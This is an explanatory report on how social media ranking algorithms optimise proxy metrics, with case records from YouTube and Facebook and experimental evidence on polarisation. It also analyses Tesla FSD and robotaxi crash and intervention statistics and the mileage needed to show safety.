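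Meta also complicated the results by changing the feed algorithm during the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Grabowicz and others found that the altered algorithm cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin. The control group therefore saw less misinformation than usual for part of the study. This probably exaggerates how much the chronological feed increased exposure to untrustworthy content, and the null result on attitudes may not apply to Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

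### Why switching an algorithm off may change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues found political effects on opinions about current issues, but not on polarisation. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithm disliked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

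The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and some users responded by following conservative activists. After seven weeks on the algorithm, users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched to it. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still follows many of the accounts it led them to. The 2020 Meta experiments tested only switching the algorithm off, so they could have missed effects that had built up earlier.

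This is also a real case of a system shaping its own data, as the simulations of recommenders predicted. The algorithm has influenced the choices behind the chronological feed, which is supposed to show what people chose for themselves. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their baseline. However, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to new content, and Gauthier and colleagues could adjust only for the differences they measured.

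Deactivation experiments measure the effect of the whole platform, including followed accounts, friends' posts and advertising, so they can't show how much of it is due to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues recount that, in a study by Allcott and colleagues, political polarisation fell among users who left Facebook in 2018. In another experiment, before the 2020 election, a randomly chosen subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Facebook deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

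There is less evidence on wellbeing, and most of it shows no clear effect. Switching X's algorithm on or off did not significantly change how satisfied people were with their lives. Six months of altered ranking on three platforms had no detectable effect on wellbeing either. The Twitter audit showed that individual posts change how readers feel at the time, but apparently not enough to change their answers to broader questions weeks later. An average effect near zero could still hide harm to a small group of users.

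### Tests of other rankings

Piccardi and colleagues tested a targeted fix on X in July and August 2024 (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Their browser extension identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in participants' feeds. Among 1,256 participants, seeing fewer hostile posts for ten days warmed feelings toward the other party by about 2 points out of 100, and seeing more cooled them by about as much. Milli and colleagues report that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

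Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose three of their five ranking methods through a peer-reviewed competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves:

- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same while also moving down insults and outrage;
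- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicts both sides will find valuable;
- adding news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Across the five methods, polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they felt warmer toward the other party and partly because they felt cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare the change with about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. A recent review of other attempts to reduce polarisation found an average reduction of 5.4 points, but most of those were one-off interventions, whereas a feed can keep working indefinitely.

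Only the second and fifth methods individually had statistically significant effects on polarisation. The added news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Across all five methods, there was no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If no method had any effect and the outcomes were independent, about 40% of such experiments would still produce at least one significant result by chance. The effect on polarisation is more believable than that suggests, because all five estimates pointed the same way and earlier experiments had found effects of a similar size. Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the survey at the end received only 3,739 responses. Those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

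Use changed only slightly, and the direction depended on the platform. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise is surprising if X already ranks posts to maximise time. The company may be optimising something else, or its algorithm may not maximise time very well. The method based on approval from both sides was an exception. It reduced time on X and had no significant effect elsewhere.

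The change made users' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The method that moved insults and outrage down reduced polarisation without significantly worsening reported experience, so it is the most promising of the five for a company that cares about both.

The extensions worked only on desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones. The tests also changed only the participants' feeds, so creators still had reason to write for the original algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect because creators would adapt, but experiments on individual users can't confirm this.

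### Ranking by what users say

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by users' answers. From the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, they kept the ten the person most wanted to see. These posts were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by political opponents. Posts attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while posts attacking the other side stayed about as common.

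A small change avoided much of this problem. Many posts received the same rating, and when the researchers broke those ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without showing people more posts from their own side. A real platform would have far more than twenty posts to choose from, including civil posts by political opponents that some users might welcome. Since nobody used the simulated feed, the study couldn't measure how much engagement it would lose.

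Platforms already make some use of survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies train models to predict answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and include the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to return. This partly answers the critics, but the evidence comes from company tests that outsiders can't check, and engagement still dominates the rankings. Companies that earn money from advertising have a reason to give the predicted answers little weight if more weight reduces the time people spend on the platform.

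Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so models predict them less accurately. They are also a proxy metric, as clicks are. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers, because people may give the answers they think researchers want or say they want things they then ignore. And some of what people sincerely want may be bad for public debate, such as a feed without their political opponents.

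## Case records of feeds that changed their target

Experiments can show that a feed promotes posts its users don't want, but they rarely show how that happened. Company posts and leaked memos are better sources for that. YouTube and Facebook both changed what their feeds optimise after finding that the old target rewarded the wrong things. Sometimes the learning system had promoted whatever scored well, sometimes creators had worked out what scored well and made more of it, and sometimes managers had chosen or kept a faulty target because it suited the business.

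### YouTube counts clicks, then minutes

YouTube's early recommender showed everyone the most popular videos, and few people watched them, as YouTube recalls in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. In 2011 its engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. The team considered this a success until it noticed that people often skipped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones, according to a Business Insider article reposted on VideoNuze.

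YouTube illustrates the problem with counting clicks using the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match but finds someone in a bedroom talking about it. If this happens four times before the fan finds the match, a system that counts clicks records five successes, compared with one if the match had come up first.

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube admitted that its old target had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave thumbnails of cleavage as an example. The software contributed to the problem by maximising the target engineers had set, and creators contributed by supplying misleading titles and pictures. YouTube didn't say in the post how much of the problem came from creators who meant to mislead.

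In 2012 YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time, and then did the same for search. Views fell by 20% at once. The company said that total viewing time rose immediately, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen, while the average time per video had grown from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% drop in views and a 17% rise in minutes per view would cut total viewing time by about 7%, though the two figures may cover different weeks. YouTube's post does not give total viewing time before and after the change.

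Creators adapted to the new target too. Some made shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would help, because it was optimising how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including the videos watched afterwards. Creators have little control over what people watch next, so this target was harder to game.

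Watch time still had a weakness, and this one came from management. YouTube wrote that longer viewing signalled happier viewers, and also that it had a lot of growing to do because the average household watched several hours of television a day. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session length doesn't show whether users are interested or hooked.

### Asking viewers for stars

YouTube later conceded that not all watch time is equal, giving the example of staying up late watching random videos. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News reported that the survey measure was meant to keep viewers from feeling bad after hours of uninspired videos.

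The resulting metric, "valued watchtime", counts the minutes a viewer spends on a video only if they rate it four or five stars out of five. A ten-minute tutorial rated five stars therefore counts for more than two hours of videos rated three stars. YouTube surveys only some viewers and few of them answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against survey answers withheld from training, but that check covers only people who answer surveys. If viewers who regret staying up late to watch tend to close the app without answering, the model could be wrong about them and still pass the check.

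YouTube doesn't always follow its viewer satisfaction surveys. Some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend those videos. People assess videos under published guidelines, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, and says Americans then spent 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to.

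When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% higher over two and a half months than it was without limits. If that figure is right, the recommender had been promoting videos that didn't serve its own target over a longer period. Google's study of ad load found a similar difference between immediate and later responses.

YouTube kept its older measures when it added newer ones. Fortune reported that YouTube introduced two internal metrics around 2019, "quality watch time" and total time on the site. In 2025, Search Engine Journal still described click rate and watch time as important, along with how viewers say they feel.

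### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook's record is more detailed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator in 2021. The Wall Street Journal published the first account of the change, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and the company never fully worked out why. In January 2018 it announced that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as giving up viewing time for the sake of users' wellbeing. According to internal memos, another reason was the fear that people who had stopped interacting would eventually leave.

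The new metric was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It gave points to each interaction:

- 1 for a like;
- 5 for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare without added text;
- 15 for a reply to an event invitation, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, or 30, according to Hagey and Horwitz;
- 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, which meant roughly five different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video.

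Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the two people's relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word comment from one stranger to another therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was an insult or a condolence.

Metz describes how Facebook's staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about how, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more the people who wrote them would then post. So the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting, not only what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society,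 noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the feed already used likes, comments and shares. It also said it had run three tests on users before the launch. By the company's measures, the change worked for a while, as the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but Metz reports that people spent more time looking at the feed during 2018. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September they had identified 11 countries that needed more video in their feeds. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

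### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But an internal Facebook analysis that November supported part of his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

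Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard comparable complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and Spanish politics was bitter at the time over Catalan independence. Still, the complaints came from several countries with different politics, and the parties were describing their own behaviour, not just their rivals'. This is the clearest case of creators adapting to a proxy, and many did so reluctantly.

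Ordinary users also gamed the ranking. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, so people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

### What managers changed, and when

The proposed remedies were often simple. Part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", raised a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this part for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed a wider change to Zuckerberg. She reported that he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

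Staff had documented the harm by then, so management was responsible for the decision to protect the metric. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

The emoji weights took about three years to correct. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces them through the documents.

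| Date | Like | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the newspaper's headline because Facebook had raised the weight of all the new emoji, not just anger. So the change at first looks more like carelessness than an attempt to promote rage. But by 2019 staff knew that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, and managers rejected a proposal to weight the emoji differently. Zuckerberg had told a user that the angry button could signal dislike, but pressing it caused Facebook to show more posts of the same kind.

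The "angry" reaction's total effect was probably modest. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry clicks would total about 2 billion points, against 63 billion for likes. The weight mattered most for posts where angry reactions were concentrated. Comments and reshares, at up to 30 points, probably did more to promote arguments.

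When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. They also found that users were just as active as before, so the trade-off that managers had guarded against didn't appear in this case.

Other faults had little to do with creators' strategies. Facebook's ranking score had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which still left a post with a billion points at the top of the feed. Managers also gave live video up to 600 times the normal weight to encourage people to use it, and some poor videos spread extremely fast as a result.

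Facebook rejected the general charge. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, denied that the company ignored inconvenient research, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations, and argued that some proposed fixes weren't worth their drawbacks. A spokesman said that ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. The spokesman's point is fair, but it doesn't address the parties' complaint that ranking had changed what they posted.

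Documents from Instagram show that some employees proposed a different kind of target, with formal goals for reducing bad experiences as users define them (U.S. Senate, 2023). Supporters argued that data drove almost all work at the company, so it needed data on these experiences before anyone would act on the problem.

### Addictive design in court

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The verdict wasn't unanimous. TikTok and Snap had settled before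 the trial.

Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that the judge told jurors to disregard the content the plaintiff saw, because US law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Her lawyers instead pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. People at the companies chose those features, so the case is mainly about managers' decisions and offers little evidence about what a ranking algorithm learned. The jury had to decide whether negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, a lower bar than sole cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life. YouTube said that she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos, and that its platform is more like television than social media.

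Both companies are contesting the jury's verdict. In June the judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed days later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). The case is a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides judge how similar claims might fare. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case under the state's child exploitation laws.

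The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, partly over whether their designs encourage addictive behaviour. These were suspicions at that stage, and only a final decision by the Commission can establish a breach.

### Weaknesses of the record

Many of the Facebook documents are posts and comments from an internal discussion site. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee who had worked on the problem said that staff could post about anything, often with little context, and that many who posted had no part in the decisions. Because the published copies omit names and job titles, readers can't easily tell careful analysis from a stray remark. Memos that report a test result or a meeting with Zuckerberg deserve more weight than arguments in the comments.

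YouTube's posts have the opposite problem, because the company wrote them for creators and the public, and each describes an old metric's faults after a replacement was ready. No comparable set of YouTube memos has leaked, so YouTube's history may look smoother than Facebook's only because outsiders have seen less of it. Both companies also became case studies because something went wrong, so these cases leave out platforms whose proxies served users well.

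Outsiders also cannot compare Facebook after 2018 with a Facebook that never adopted MSI. The company ran internal comparisons, including a survey of a 2018 holdout listed in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin. But comparing a holdout with other users misses how parties and publishers adapted, because both groups could see their posts.

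## Crash and intervention records as fleets grew

A fleet's crash records could show whether learning from deployment improved its driving. Tesla's customers drove about 2.6 times as many miles with FSD in the twelve months covered by its October 2026 safety report as in the period covered by its first FSD report, in November 2025, and they went about 18% further between serious crashes. The gain looks real on city streets, but there is little sign of one on highways. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning, because a person supervised all those miles and the software, the drivers and the mix of roads kept changing.

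### Tesla's published series

Tesla's older series covers Autopilot, which is simpler than FSD. TeslaMagz (2025) reports 7.63 million miles per crash in the first quarter of 2024, and 7.44 million, 6.69 million and 6.36 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Crash rates tend to rise toward winter, but the latest figure is also about 9% lower than in the third quarter of 2024, when it was close to 7 million. Electrek (2025) pointed out that people use Autopilot mainly on limited-access highways, the safest roads, so comparing it with the national average means little. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because Tesla stopped publishing the series for over a year and changed earlier figures when it resumed.

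The FSD series is more detailed. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that the November 2025 edition listed 715 major collisions in North America over more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.11 million miles. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD* gives a rate of one per 5.3 million miles for February 2026. On 27 October 2026, Tesla's page listed 1,579 major collisions over 9.48 billion miles, or one per 6.01 million, according to the French site Tesla Mag.

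The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since with that many collisions its 95% range is about 8% to 28%. City driving also grew from 36% of FSD miles to 42% between the two editions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. City streets have about three times as many major collisions per mile as highways, so this shift alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%. The overall rate instead fell by 15%, which suggests that the rate on a fixed mix of roads fell by about 20%.

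That is 11 to 15% fewer collisions for each doubling of annual miles. Li Auto's team found that open-loop error fell 12% with each doubling of training data, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since the extra driving may have added little to Tesla's training data.

### The same roads a year apart

The dashboard Tesla prepared for European regulators gives a finer breakdown, but only for cars with the company's newer computer, from January to October of 2024 and 2025. Those cars' FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times over that time.

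| Road | FSD miles, 2024 | FSD miles, 2025 | FSD collisions per million miles, 2024 | FSD collisions per million miles, 2025 | Manual driving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 288 million | 1,206 million | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 41 million | 201 million | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector (busy town streets) | 79 million | 423 million | 0.672 | 0.383 | 0.760 |
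| Local access (residential streets) | 13 million | 82 million | 1.039 | 0.597 | 0.999 |

The table counts major collisions, and its last column covers Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The FSD collision rate fell by 40 to 43% on all three kinds of non-highway road. Only the drop on urban collectors is statistically significant on its own. Together, the three kinds of road had 77 collisions in 2024 and 240 in 2025, and their combined rate fell by 41%, far more than chance would explain. The rate for manual driving fell by 10% on arterials and barely changed elsewhere.

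On highways, the FSD rate rose by 17%. Tesla correctly says this isn't statistically significant, since the 2024 figure rests on only 29 collisions. It also says manual driving got worse on highways, by 4.6% for cars with active safety features. That number comes from a regression, while the plain manual rate in the same dashboard fell slightly, from 0.215 to 0.213. The safest reading is that four times the mileage brought no measurable gain on highways, where FSD was already involved in about half as many major collisions per mile as manual drivers.

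The quarterly figures also fit poorly with the idea that safety improves steadily as miles accumulate. On urban collectors, FSD had 25 major collisions in the second quarter of 2024 and 13 in the third, over about 27 million miles in each quarter. The rate roughly halved while quarterly mileage stayed flat, though with so few collisions, some of the drop may be luck. Over the following year, quarterly mileage on these roads grew almost sixfold, but the rate fell by only another 23%. New software releases could cause a sudden drop like the first one. They may depend on earlier miles, but they also bring larger networks and new training methods, and these causes can't be separated using the dashboard data.

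### What the driver hides

The collision rate for Teslas with FSD engaged reflects both the software and the person supervising it. If the software heads for a barrier and the person brakes in time, no collision enters the record. Tesla partly accounts for late takeovers by counting a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever was at fault, according to Tesla Mag. But if the software creates the situation and the driver takes control eight seconds before the crash, the collision counts as manual driving. Federal rules use a 30-second window.

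Interventions would measure the software more directly than crashes. Tesla says its disengagement rate has fallen along with collisions, and argues that both trends together show FSD becoming safer as people rely on it more. The best-known outside record, a crowd-sourced tracker where owners log their own drives, showed 724 highway miles per critical intervention on version 13.2, compared with 85 on version 12.5.

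An eightfold gain between two releases is far larger than anything in the crash series, and it may be overstated. The people who log drives are volunteers, often enthusiasts, and may keep to roads where they expect the car to do well. Each driver also decides what counts as critical, and one who has come to trust the car may wait out a wobble that would have prompted a takeover six months earlier. The log would then show an improvement even if the car drove no better. The gain may also owe more to the end-to-end network that took over motorway driving than to more data.

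Even so, the tracker is worth comparing with the crash record. Taken at face value, the volunteers' critical interventions fell from about 12,000 to about 1,400 per million highway miles, while the highway rate of major collisions stayed near 0.1 per million miles over roughly the same period. Most "critical" interventions therefore can't have been the only thing preventing a major collision. Either drivers took over well before any real danger, or most serious highway crashes have other causes, such as being hit from behind. Drivers may also have become less attentive as the software improved. If the software makes an eighth as many dangerous errors but drivers miss eight times the share of them, the crash rate stays the same. Whichever explanation is right, the crash rate of a supervised system can stay flat while the software gets much better, and it is weak evidence of what would happen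 without supervision.

### Choosing the comparison

Tesla claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than the average American driver. It estimates the average by dividing the miles driven on US roads by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. For its own cars, Tesla counts collisions in which an airbag or another restraint fired. The national figure can therefore include cars that drove away from a crash without their airbags firing. On the other hand, Tesla notes that many crashes never reach the police, which would make the national average look too good. One federal estimate puts the unreported share at 60% for crashes with only property damage and 32% for those with injuries. The national average also changes between editions regardless of how FSD performs, from one collision per 699,000 miles in November 2025 to one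 per 660,000 in October 2026.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, called the November 2025 report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". Part of his objection is that the cars in the US average are typically more than 12 years old. A new car of any make has better brakes and tyres, and usually automatic emergency braking.

Tesla answers that the relevant comparison is within its own fleet, where the cars and sensors are the same. Within the fleet, the advantage is three to one instead of nine to one. But this comparison has a flaw that grows as more people use FSD. Suppose that people crash once per 5 million miles on easy roads and once per 1.25 million on hard ones, and that 60 of every 100 miles are easy. If they drive every mile themselves, they average 2.3 million miles between crashes. If they hand 20 of the easy miles to software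 that drives exactly as well as they do, the software averages 5 million miles between crashes, while the people, left with a harder mix of roads, average only 2 million.

In February 2026, Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one major collision per 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By October the figure was one per 2.03 million. FSD may have been taking over more of the easy miles and leaving the harder ones to people, which is at least as likely as people driving worse.

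Comparing FSD with manual driving on the same class of road removes some of this effect. In that comparison, FSD had 45% fewer major collisions on highways and 40 to 69% fewer elsewhere. But Tesla can't adjust for weather, so a driver who switches FSD off when it starts to snow still improves FSD's record.

The reduction in collisions also varies by country. In the year to September 2026, Teslas in Australia and New Zealand had 40% fewer collisions of all kinds per kilometre with FSD than under manual control, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* (2026). The equivalent reduction in North America is about 62%, if major and minor collisions don't overlap. techAU also reported that the insurer Zurich had begun to offer FSD users in Australia lower premiums, and techAU took this as confirmation of the data. Zurich does have money at stake, but it offers the discount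 through Tesla's own insurance programme, and insurers can also use discounts to win customers.

### What outsiders can check

In the United States, car makers must report a crash to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or a vehicle was towed. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total, and found that monthly reports had reached new highs. He concedes that Tesla probably also has the most assisted miles, so the total alone is weak evidence about how safe its systems are.

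In virtually every report, Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was one the system was meant for. The software version is the most serious omission for judging whether a fleet learns, because without it nobody outside the company can compare one release with the next. Lambert's team has been matching the reports to local news stories by place, time and vehicle, which can identify individual fatal crashes but cannot establish rates.

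Motorhead used the same filings to argue that FSD is deteriorating. From January to September 2026, Tesla reported 414 crashes with airbags deployed on non-highway roads, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. But FSD mileage also grew, by about 200% off the highway and 135% on it, according to Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. Crashes per mile therefore fell slightly in the city and rose by about a tenth on highways. These comparisons are rough, since the periods don't line up and the federal figures also include Autopilot, but they match Tesla's own dashboard, where the gains were on city streets. Motorhead also claims that Tesla's reports themselves show a decline, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 5.1 to 6.0 million miles per major collision.

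### Red lights and poor visibility

Some failures matter even though they are too rare to change a crash rate much. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In one group of incidents, cars entered an intersection against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely. Six of these led to reported crashes, four of which caused injuries. In another group, cars turned or changed lanes into oncoming traffic.

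Fifty-eight incidents is a tiny number over billions of miles, but it includes only those that someone complained about or reported. Several of the red-light cases happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where the agency says Tesla has since acted to address the problem. A repeated failure at a known place is the easiest kind for a data engine to fix, because engineers know where to collect clips. It is unclear from the record whether the fix improved how the software handles similar intersections elsewhere, or how many cars ran that light before Tesla reacted.

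The investigators also want to know whether drivers had warning and time to respond, since some lane changes into opposing traffic came with little notice. Driver supervision makes the crash figures look good, but it can fail when the software errs faster than a person can react.

An earlier NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, followed four crashes in poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Clips like those Tesla collected for its snow problem in 2021 can teach a network to remember a car it has just seen, but they can't teach it to detect a pedestrian who was never visible to the cameras.

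### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Driverless cars give clearer evidence of how well the software drives, because no one in the car can intervene. Tesla began its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes in the company's federal reports. Fortune (2026) put the rate at about one crash per 57,000 miles.

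Tesla's first robotaxis without monitors started on 22 January 2026. By late July they had driven 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. In the same article, Ashok Elluswamy attributed the incidents that were reported to other road users hitting stationary robotaxis. The total passed a million miles on 3 September (Teslarati, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, 2026) and neared two million by the end of that month.

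Driverless crashes increased in August and September, but mileage rose faster, so the crash rate probably fell. Motorhead, which presents the increase as a sign of trouble, lists 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The rate was about one crash per 45,000 miles up to July and about one per 100,000 miles in August and September. With so few crashes, some of the difference could be chance.

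Neither rate can be compared with a human one, because robotaxi operators have to report scrapes that no private driver would mention to anyone. Across all 43 reports on Tesla robotaxis, with and without monitors, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). In one, a car waiting in traffic was hit from behind. In another, a car carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge and dropped off a kerb.

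In five of the crashes, a remote operator was driving, usually because the car had stopped and couldn't continue by itself. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none that describes a remote person driving. NHTSA has also been looking at reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). None of those cases involved a collision.

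### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safer than people. If human drivers cause some kind of accident at a rate of λ per mile, a car that is exactly as safe will get through n miles without one with probability

e^(−λn)

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and human drivers have a death rate of λ per mile. To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, the chance that human drivers would also have had no deaths over that distance must be 5% or less, so n must be at least 3/λ. Americans died in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles at the time, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles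 if it were as dangerous as human drivers.

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes Tesla's robotaxi safety report, which covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrian or cyclist hit. Tesla also estimated how many of each event human drivers would have caused over that distance.

| Event | Expected from human drivers in 3.1 million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence |
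|---|---|---|
| Crash with injury | 9.1 | 1.0 million |
| Crash with airbag | 4.1 | 2.3 million |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 18 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.03 | 275 million |

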